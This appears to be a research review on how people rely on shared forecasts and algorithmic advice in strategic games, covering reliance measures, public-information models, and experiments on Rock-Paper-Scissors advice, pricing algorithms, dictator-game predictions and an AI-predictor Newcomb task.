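| 0% | 10% | 37 | 26 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| 13.6% | 22.2% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 25% | 32.5% | 30.3 | 39.5 |
| 50% | 55% | 23.5 | 53 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 80 |

The usual test classifies everyone who follows a displayed forecast as right to do so if 5% of people follow it, but as over-relying if 25% do, even if they saw the same screen and reasoned in the same way.

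The test also finds mistakes that people couldn't all have avoided. When 5% follow the screen, the 85.5% of the crowd at B wrongly rejected good advice by this measure, but if even a tenth of them had moved to A, A would have become the worse choice.

### Four cases

A fairer standard is what a person could reasonably have expected the others to do. In this game, only the average share they expect to follow the screen matters to someone who wants the highest average payoff. This gives four cases:

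| | Evidence suggests fewer than 14% will follow | Evidence suggests more than 14% will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to A | Justified following | Over-reliance |
| Goes to B | Mistaken second-guessing | Justified departure |

A bad result doesn't prove that the choice was bad. Suppose nobody else follows the screen on nine days out of ten, everybody else does on the other one, and there is no way to tell which kind of day it is. Going to A earns 34.3 points on average and going to B earns 31.4, so A is the better choice. But on a day when everybody else follows the screen, going to A earns 10 points, and going to B would have earned 80.

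The choice alone doesn't show which case applies either. One person may go to A because they have seen that hardly anyone checks the screen. Another may go to A because they misread the payoffs, even though they expect half the crowd to follow the screen. Someone at B may have foreseen a crowd at A or tossed a coin. To classify these people, researchers have to know what each expected the others to do and what evidence they had for it.

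A third person may go to A without thinking about the others at all. This choice fits their belief that the screen is accurate, but they haven't considered that everyone else can see the same screen, even though they knew it. A company could help this person by showing how many people usually follow the forecast, but that wouldn't help someone who already expects a crowd and has misread the payoffs.

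First-time users may have no evidence about how many others will follow the screen. If they treat every share of followers as equally likely, they should expect half the crowd to follow, which makes B clearly better. B is also less risky, since wrongly choosing it loses at most 11 points, while wrongly choosing A can lose 70. But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would follow the screen and A would give more points. Neither "follow it" nor "don't follow it" can be the right advice for a crowd if everyone takes it.

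People who rely on the screen too much for their own good can still raise the group's average payoff. When 25% follow the screen, each of them would earn about 9 points more at B, yet the average payoff keeps rising until 38% follow, which is the welfare optimum. A city that judged the screen by total welfare would therefore want more people to over-rely on it.

### Measuring reliance by what it costs

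Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual test fails even for people deciding alone. In many studies, people with AI advice do worse than the AI system would have done alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But when researchers apply the usual test to the same results, most of the losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance.

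Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. In each case, this decision-maker follows either the person's own judgement or the system's advice, whichever is more likely to be right. A person's reliance level is how often they take the system's advice when it differs from their own judgement. They over-rely if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is lower.

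In an invented example, a person and a system disagree in 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right in each case. The system is right in 75% of the 80 ordinary cases but 25% of the 20 unusual ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the system in all the ordinary cases and none of the unusual ones.

| | Right decisions | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 75 | 20 | 5 |
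| Always follows the system | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Follows it in 80 cases picked at random | 59 | 28 | 13 |

By the usual test, even the ideal decision-maker over-relies 20 times and under-relies 5 times. The person who always follows the system relies on it too much and makes 10 fewer correct decisions than the ideal decision-maker, which Guo and colleagues call a reliance loss. The person who follows the system at random follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker but makes 16 fewer correct decisions because they follow it in the wrong cases, which is a discrimination loss.

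To calculate the two losses from real data, Guo and colleagues first find the best score possible at the person's level of reliance. The reliance loss is the gap between that score and the ideal one, and the discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the person's own. They divide both by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the person alone or the system alone, whichever scores better. In the example, this gain is 10 decisions, so the reliance loss is 1 and the discrimination loss is 1.6.

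Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, including one in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. People relied on the advice more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions. The original researchers had instead suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the system too much.

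In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from human judgement. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the system's came closer to the ideal reliance level, but were slightly worse at telling which of the system's predictions to follow.

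The ideal may be too demanding, because most cases in these data were unique and an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data could in effect learn the answer to each one. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a coarser version that grouped similar cases. Their method requires a record of what people would have decided alone and a choice between just two recommendations.

Researchers could calculate the best choices for one person while holding everyone else's choices fixed. Measuring mistakes by the points lost would be useful because many mistakes hardly matter. If 15% of the crowd follow the screen, a follower loses only about 1 point by being at A, but the usual test counts this the same as a loss of 70. However, people couldn't all make these best choices at once. If everyone followed the forecast on the same days, A would be full on those days.

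The taxi experiment provides little evidence about whether people can tell when a forecast is worth following. For level-2 participants, departing from the forecast was right in nearly every round, so they never had to work out when to follow it. An experiment could test this ability by varying the number of followers and giving participants some clue to how many there would be.

### Measuring influence without a right answer

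Researchers can also measure how strongly a forecast influences people, without judging whether it should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a numerical scale.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, propose a causal measure for decisions with no agreed right answer, such as whom a university should admit. Their "algorithmic sensitivity" is the average change in the decision about the same person when the decision-maker sees a more favourable prediction instead of a less favourable one:

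sensitivity = average of (decision with the higher score − decision with the lower score),

where a decision counts as 1 for admission and 0 for rejection.

Nobody can observe the decisions that the same applicant would receive under both scores, so the researchers randomised which score admissions officers saw for 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. The scores, from 1 to 10, came from two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission with similar overall accuracy. One model was trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. They gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and these scores differed by about two points on average.

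Among those applicants, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter. The experiment rules out officers simply obeying the score, but the score may still have influenced them enough to matter to applicants.

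Even an effect of zero would have more than one explanation. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have paid little attention to the score, or may have taken it seriously but ignored small differences. Low sensitivity to a forecast therefore doesn't show whether people are too sceptical of it or use it wisely.

Researchers would have to change the measure to use it for shared forecasts, because Lee and colleagues assume that the score shown for one applicant doesn't affect the decision about another. Changing a taxi company's forecast for one driver is a different experiment from changing it for all drivers, who may react differently to a forecast that everyone sees. To measure the effect of a public forecast, researchers would have to randomise it by group instead of by individual.

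### Why a shared forecast can deserve extra weight

People often combine a forecast with what they already know, so reliance can also be a matter of degree. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each choose a number. They lose points for being far from an unknown true value and for being further than others are from everyone else's choices. A number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much matching the others matters. Each person's best choice is

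(1 − r) × their estimate of the true value + r × their estimate of the average choice.

Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. Call the precision of the public signal α and that of each private signal β. Someone who only wanted to estimate the true value would give the public signal a weight of

α / (α + β).

To find the equilibrium weight, suppose that the others give a weight of k to their private signals and 1 − k to the public one. In a large group, the errors in the private signals cancel out, so the average choice is k times the true value plus 1 − k times the public signal. Putting this into the formula for the best choice gives

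(1 − r + rk) × estimate of the true value + r(1 − k) × public signal.

The estimate itself gives the private signal a weight of β/(α + β). At equilibrium, each person uses the same weights as the others, so k must equal (1 − r + rk) × β/(α + β). Solving for k, the weight on the public signal is

1 − k = α / (α + β(1 − r)).

This weight is larger than α/(α + β) whenever r is above zero. With equally precise signals and r = 0.5, the weight is two-thirds instead of a half, which is why the equilibrium guess was about 196.7 in the earlier example with clues of 200 and 190. The public signal gets the extra weight because it helps people predict one another's guesses as well as the true value.

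Morris and Shin call this "overreaction" but stress that it doesn't require irrationality. Given what the others do, a person who gave the public signal less weight would earn less, so of the four cases, this is justified following.

Giving the public signal extra weight can still hurt the group, which in this model benefits only from being close to the truth. Suppose r = 0.75 and private signals have an average squared error of 1 and are eight times as precise as the public one. Giving the public signal a weight of one-ninth would reduce the error to 0.89. At equilibrium, people give it one-third, and the error rises to 1.33. With this value of r, the public signal makes the group worse off if it is less than half as precise as the private ones.

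Public forecasts may seldom be that poor. Cornand and Heinemann cite evidence that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts had smaller errors than commercial ones.

For congestion, the result reverses. Morris and Shin also consider people who want to choose a lower number when they expect others to choose a higher one. If ρ measures how strongly they respond to the average choice, the public signal's share of the total weight is

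α / (α + β(1 + ρ)).

With equal precision and ρ = 1, the weight on the shared forecast is one-third instead of a half. A driver who weights the forecast by its accuracy alone therefore relies on it too much, because other drivers are using it too. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, also contrast the two kinds of game and find that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the overall outcome more volatile.

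The model assumes that the signals concern something people can't change, such as how many passengers will leave a concert. It doesn't cover a forecast of where the other drivers will go, because drivers can make that forecast wrong by reacting to it.

### How much weight people give it

In the experiment with pairs of players described earlier, Cornand and Heinemann could compare the weight people gave the shared clue with both standards. The table shows the average weights in 12 of their 18 sessions. Where a session had enough rounds to split, the average covers only the later ones.

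| Importance of matching (r) | Weight its accuracy deserves | Equilibrium weight | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 77% |

People gave the shared clue more weight as matching became more important, but still less than the equilibrium weight. Practice didn't bring them significantly closer to it when r was 0.25 or 0.5.

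They may have failed to learn because the mistake lost them so few points. With r = 0.5, if two partners both gave the shared clue a weight of 56%, either one would have gained less than 1 point per round by switching alone to the best weight (the maximum payoff was 200). If both had moved to the equilibrium weight, each would have gained about 4 points.

Cornand and Heinemann's participants misjudged their partners' beliefs less when asked about them after playing the games. To predict a partner's estimate of the number, participants should have given the shared clue a weight of 75%. They gave it 57% when asked near the start of a session, and 72% in the sessions where the question came after the games.

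In that experiment, the shared and private clues were equally accurate. *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) varied the accuracy of the shared clue. Its 108 participants played in groups of six in Lyon. In each round, they first estimated an unknown number and then played a matching game. The private clue was always within 10 of the number, while the shared clue was within 5, 10 or 20.

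| Weight on the shared clue | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number: best | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Estimating the number: observed | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Game with r = 0.5: equilibrium | 95% | 67% | 16% |
| Game with r = 0.5: observed | 75% | 66% | 48% |
| Game with r = 0.85: equilibrium | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Game with r = 0.85: observed | 86% | 75% | 61% |

People gave too little weight to an accurate shared clue and too much to an inaccurate one. They gave the least accurate clue 27 percentage points too much weight even when they were only estimating the number, and 32 points too much in the game with r = 0.5. Most of what looks like an excessive wish to match others may therefore come from misjudging the clue's accuracy. Baeriswyl and Cornand note that Dale and Morgan (2012) also found that people gave too much weight to an inaccurate shared clue.

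The experiment's design may explain part of this pattern. Participants had to choose a number between their two clues, so someone who should have given the shared clue a weight of 9% could give it far too much weight but only slightly too little. Careless choices would therefore pull the average weight towards 50%. *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest* (Cornand and Baeriswyl, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people often chose the midpoint when the shared clue was inaccurate. Weak incentives don't explain this, because straying from the best weight reduced payoffs more when the shared clue was inaccurate than when it was accurate.

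Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that it may be better not to publish an inaccurate forecast. Their results support this more for games than for decisions made alone. Using only the private clue would give an average squared error of about 33. Always giving the least accurate shared clue the 36% weight observed in decisions made alone would reduce this to about 31, but the 48% weight observed in the game with r = 0.5 would raise it to about 40.

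People also have to decide whether to look at a forecast. In *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019), participants divided their attention between two sources and saw each source more clearly the more attention they gave it. When they had a reason to match others, they paid more attention to the more public source and gave it more weight, but both effects were weaker than the theory predicts. A driver who seems to give a forecast too little weight may not have looked at it closely.

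Participants in these experiments knew how accurate each clue was, which is what an uncertainty display would tell them. When estimating the number, they adjusted the weight they gave each clue in the right direction as accuracy changed, but by only 36 percentage points when they should have adjusted it by 82. A taxi company that showed its drivers how uncertain its demand forecast was could expect them to adjust only partly too. Relying too much on a poor forecast would also be a bigger mistake for those drivers than for people trying to match one another, although none of these experiments tested a congestion game.

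## How people use algorithmic advice and predictions in games

A taxi company could replace its forecast with more specific help. It could predict what the other drivers will do ("60% will go to West"), leaving each driver to work out the best response. It could recommend an action ("go to East") that already accounts for what it expects the others to do. Or it could predict the driver's own choice ("you will go to North"), which gives no direct information about passengers or competitors but might still change where the driver goes.

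People show algorithm aversion when they reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than their own judgement, especially after seeing it make a mistake. They show algorithm appreciation when they prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Most of the evidence for both comes from people deciding alone. In a game, people may also reject advice because they expect an opponent to anticipate it, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that they rely on the algorithm too little.

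### Advice in Rock-Paper-Scissors

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied advice in Rock-Paper-Scissors. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose each option at random a third of the time, and no advice can help either of them. But people tend to play in patterns, such as repeating an option that has just won and dropping one that has just lost. The researchers took a successful algorithm from a programming contest and trained it on about 10,000 rounds against people. It looks for patterns in the opponent's past moves and uses them to recommend an option.

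The 176 participants, mostly students, each played four sets of 50 rounds. They played the first set against one another, the second against the algorithm, and the last two with advice available. In one of these, half of the participants got advice and played against the other half, who had none. In the other, everyone got advice and played against a second copy of the algorithm. Participants with advice first picked an option, then saw the recommendation and could switch. After each round, they could see what both choices would have earned.

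The advice was only slightly better than people's own judgement. Against human opponents, always following it raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, that would raise the score over 50 rounds from about 47.8 points to 52.3.

When the advice contradicted their first choice, participants rejected it 50.2% of the time. They averaged 50.1 points, roughly halfway between the two scores. If the lower score is for their own first choices, they would have done about as well by tossing a coin to decide whether to switch to the advised choice. They therefore seem to have followed the advice too little and been unable to tell which advice to reject, but this lost them only about 2 points in 50 rounds.

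People varied widely around the average. The half who rejected the least advice turned down 19.8% of it and outscored their opponents, while the other half rejected 50.9% and did worse than theirs. The gap between the two groups grew as the game went on.

### Why people kept rejecting the advice

The table shows how often participants with human opponents rejected advice, depending on what happened in the previous round. It includes advice that matched their first choice, which they rarely rejected.

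| Result of the last round | Had followed the advice | Had rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

People who had followed the advice became more likely to reject it after a draw, and even more likely after a loss. People who had rejected it were as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win. Some of the gap between the columns is due to certain people rejecting more advice throughout, but Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared each person's rounds only with that person's other rounds.

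Draws are especially informative because each of the other two options would have either won or lost. Participants who rejected advice that contradicted their choice and then drew were more likely to reject advice again than if they had followed it and drawn, even when they could see that the rejected advice would have won. After a loss, they were also more likely to reject advice again, unless the rejected advice would have won.

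Gill and colleagues conclude that people tolerated their own mistakes more than the algorithm's, and needed strong evidence to change their approach. The design may have contributed, because people had to choose before seeing the advice and may have been reluctant to switch, whatever its source. No group got the same advice from a person, so we can't tell how much of the reluctance was aversion to algorithms.

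The more often the advice would have won in the first five rounds, the less often participants rejected contradicting advice later (a correlation of −0.29). Losing advice in those rounds had no clear effect. Over the first 25 rounds, the correlations with later rejection were similar in size, at 0.30 for losing advice and −0.26 for winning advice. Participants who reported more familiarity with algorithms also rejected less advice, although the researchers asked about familiarity only after the games.

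Against the copy of the algorithm, participants rejected 61.3% of contradicting advice and averaged 49.3 points. Losing after following the advice no longer made them significantly more likely to reject it next time. Gill and colleagues suggest that people saw no competitive advantage in advice from an algorithm no stronger than their opponent. That could be a sensible reason to ignore it, so the extra rejections aren't necessarily mistakes. By contrast, in an earlier pricing experiment by Schauer and Schnurr, which Gill and colleagues cite, advice influenced people's prices when their competitor was an algorithm but not when it was a person.

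The advice in Rock-Paper-Scissors was also private. Gill and colleagues point out that opponents who know about such advice may try to play at random, and the advice is worthless if they succeed. A taxi company that publishes a recommendation to all its drivers faces a similar problem.

### Price advice that was too high

Advice can also help competitors keep prices high. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let them raise rents together. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) tested in two experiments whether biased recommendations can have this effect.

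In the first experiment, 107 people in the UK played ten rounds in groups of three that changed every round. Each player named a price from 10 to 100. The player with the lowest price earned that amount, and the others earned nothing. At the only Nash equilibrium, everyone charges 10. One set of players got no advice. In a second set, each player saw a different recommended price, which the computer drew at random from a distribution with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 10. In a third set, all three competitors saw the same recommendation. After each round, players learned their group's prices and their own profit.

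Following this advice is a mistake if the others follow it too. If everyone sees 55 and two players charge it, the third player earns 54 by charging 54, compared with about 18 by charging 55. When recommendations are private and both competitors follow theirs, a player's best price is about 40, whatever the player's own recommendation is. Shared advice is therefore more useful than private advice to someone who wants to undercut the others.

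Players priced well below the advice from the start. Private advice raised the estimated starting price from about 31 to 37, but this increase was significant only in a one-sided test. Shared advice didn't raise the starting price. Prices then fell in both advice groups, levelling off at about 20 with private advice and 17 with shared advice. Without advice, the average price stayed at about 33.

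Average prices were lower with advice meant to raise them than with no advice. Rebholz and colleagues attribute much of the high average without advice to a few people who kept naming very high prices, perhaps to signal that they wanted to cooperate. Profits followed a similar path with and without advice. The lower prices therefore don't show that the advice made the market more competitive.

The recommendations still had some influence. With private advice, players priced above their recommendation in only 3.6% of decisions. When the researchers shuffled the recommendations between rounds, this figure rose to 10.8%. Rebholz and colleagues call the advice a "soft upper bound" and suggest that players thought pricing above it was risky because others might trust the advice. They acknowledge that the recommended number might instead simply have stuck in players' minds.

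### Advice to produce less

In the second experiment, 129 people in fixed groups of three chose how much to produce. The market price fell as total output rose. At equilibrium, each player produces 24.75 units. If all three cut output to 16.5 units, each earns a third more, but any one of them could then earn even more by producing 33.

One group of players saw a recommendation based on the best response to what their rivals had produced in the previous round. A second group saw the average of the three players' best responses. A third saw their own best response minus 8.25 units, and a fourth got no advice.

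Individual best-response advice helped players settle near the equilibrium. Players given the lowered recommendations kept producing less and earning more than they would have at equilibrium. Players without advice unexpectedly drifted towards higher output.

The effect of the biased advice may have lasted longer in the quantity game because following it lost players less profit. In the price game, a seller earns nothing if a competitor undercuts them. In the quantity game, a player who produces 8.25 units less than the best response loses only about 11% of their profit if the other two produce the equilibrium amount. Each player relies on the advice more than is in their own interest, but if all three cut back a little, they all earn more and their customers pay higher prices.

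### Recommending a price or setting it

Participants in both of these experiments got advice whether or not they wanted it, but those in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) could choose. The 300 participants played in pairs as sellers, each setting a whole-number price from 0 to 5. If the lower price was 4 or less, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices were equal. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another. Everyone played five games, with a new random pairing for each.

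The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations against other algorithms. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous round, or if both charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1, which punishes a seller who undercuts. Two sellers who charge 4 earn 120 points each per round. A seller who undercuts by charging 3 earns 180, but then earns 30 in the punishment round, a total of 210 over two rounds instead of 240. Participants learned about the algorithm's past performance and played 15 practice rounds against it.

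One group of 100 participants had no algorithm. Another 100 could let the algorithm set all their prices, a choice they made at the start of each game. The rest could ask for its recommendations and override them whenever they liked. On average, 53% of the second group handed over their pricing and 82% of the third asked for recommendations, but both shares fell over the five games. The table shows the average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices.

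| | No algorithm | Delegation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Last game | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Without an algorithm, people learned to keep prices high together. With either form of algorithmic help, prices in the last game were significantly lower.

Delegation worked perfectly when both sellers chose it, but often only one did. In 44 of the 127 games between a person and the algorithm, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then charged 1 to end its punishment. Doing this throughout earns an average of 105 points a round, less than the 120 from always charging 4, but leaves the other seller with only 15. Normann and colleagues think these people wanted to do better than their opponent, even if they earned less themselves. Sellers who had delegated earned an average of 21 points a round when they met this strategy and 90 when they didn't. Meeting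 it probably discouraged them from delegating again.

On average, though, sellers earned more when they delegated. They earned 120 points a round instead of 95 when the other seller had also delegated, and 57 instead of 50 when the other seller had not. The falling use of delegation therefore looks like under-reliance, although sellers who delegated may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

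### Overriding a punishment

Recommendations failed for a different reason, which was that participants often did not follow them. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended the punishment price of 1, they priced above it in 32% to 43% of cases. This does not restore cooperation if only one seller does it, because the algorithm keeps recommending 1. Punishments lasted an average of 1.9 rounds instead of one, and the longest lasted 21.

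Pricing above the recommendation isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose both sellers see a recommended price of 1 and choose between 1 and 4. The table shows what one of them earns.

| | Other seller charges 1 | Other seller charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Charges 4 | 0 | 120 |

This is a coordination game like the stag hunt. Charging 4 earns more in that round if the other seller has more than a one in three chance of doing the same. If both charge 4, the algorithm also goes back to recommending 4. But when people overrode a recommendation of 1, they charged about 2.7 on average, so many must have charged 2 or 3. Those prices can't end the punishment, whatever the other seller does.

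Normann and colleagues suggest that people accepted the algorithm in general but rejected particular recommendations, and call this "advice-specific" algorithm aversion. But people who misunderstood the punishment rule, or who expected the other seller to raise the price too, would have behaved in much the same way. Participants also had only a vague idea of whether the other seller was using recommendations. On average, they put the chance at 59% when the other seller was using them and 46% when the other seller wasn't.

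This second-guessing benefited customers by keeping prices down. Normann and colleagues warn regulators against assuming that pricing algorithms always help sellers collude. But people in this experiment could refuse or override the algorithm, and the second experiment by Rebholz and colleagues suggests that recommendations can still reduce competition in other markets.

### Predicting how much someone will give

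People who see a prediction of their own choice may go along with it or defy it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested this with 754 people in a dictator game. Each participant decided how much of 200 points (worth £2) to give to another person, who had no say.

A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as age, gender and income to predict whether someone would give at most 25%, between 25% and 50%, or more than 50%. It was right 61.7% of the time in tests, and the researchers told participants that this was 85% better than random guessing. But roughly 70% of the decisions in the data fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been right more often.

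People who saw the model's prediction for them gave 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% for people who didn't. The amounts they gave weren't significantly further outside the predicted range, so there was little sign that people in general were defying the model. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who said they disliked restrictions on their freedom gave less than the predicted range when they saw a prediction.

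The prediction itself may not have reduced giving. In another group, some participants read that a "human expert" had found the tool unhelpful and decided not to show them a prediction. They gave only about 29%. The way the researchers presented the tool may have made people less generous, whether or not they saw its prediction.

### Faith in an AI predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't see the prediction before choosing, and their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes.

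By causal reasoning, people should take both boxes, because this pays $1 more whatever is in Box B. By evidential reasoning, a person's choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If it is right with probability q, then

taking only Box B earns 3q dollars on average

taking both earns 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars on average

The two are equal when q is two-thirds, so evidential reasoning favours taking only Box B if the AI is right more often than that.

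In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random generator. The supposed AI made no real predictions, so everyone who took only Box B lost a dollar.

Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain these choices. Participants in the second study thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, and even evidential reasoning favours taking both boxes when that figure is below two-thirds. People who took only Box B didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their choice as tied to the prediction.

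Naito and Shirado report that taking only Box B reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted. The baseline is an ideal group in which everybody takes both boxes. Compared with the groups that had a random device, where some people also took only Box B, the reduction is about 7% to 30%.

The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In a third study, participants read about imaginary situations, such as deciding whether to attend a second job interview when the first company had already predicted their decision. They gave up the extra benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

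In the last study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result each time. When the AI always predicted they would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, and the share who took only Box B fell to 31% by the final round. This made the AI's prediction more accurate, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take both boxes and get the dollar.

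### Which of these choices were over-reliance?

The experiments differ in how much they reveal about what the advice was worth and what people could expect others to do.

| Study | Game | Quality of the advice or prediction | Feedback | Can it identify over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | Rock-Paper-Scissors | Slightly better than people's own choices | Result of both choices | On average, but not in single rounds |
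| Rebholz and colleagues | Price and quantity competition | Best response or deliberately biased | Group's prices and own profit (price game) | Yes for actual rivals' choices, but not for what players expected |
| Normann and colleagues | Repeated price competition | Profitable if both sellers follow it | Prices and profits | For delegation on average, but not for most overrides |
| Gorny and colleagues | Dictator game | Right about 62% of the time | None before the only choice | No, because giving depends on preferences |
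| Naito and Shirado | Newcomb's problem | No real prediction | After the choice | Only if causal reasoning is the right standard |

Participants in the last two studies had no other player's choice to react to, because the recipient in the dictator game makes no decision and the Newcomb task has no opponent. The studies do suggest that showing drivers a prediction of their own choice could affect them in ways unrelated to passengers or traffic.

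None of the five studies tested whether showing uncertainty helps. Gorny and colleagues predicted a range but had no comparison group that saw a single number. Rebholz and colleagues varied whether competitors saw the same recommendation, not how certain it looked. Rock-Paper-Scissors would suit such a test well because an opponent's next move is probably easier to predict in some rounds than in others. Showing the algorithm's confidence might help people who now seem to accept and reject its advice almost at random.
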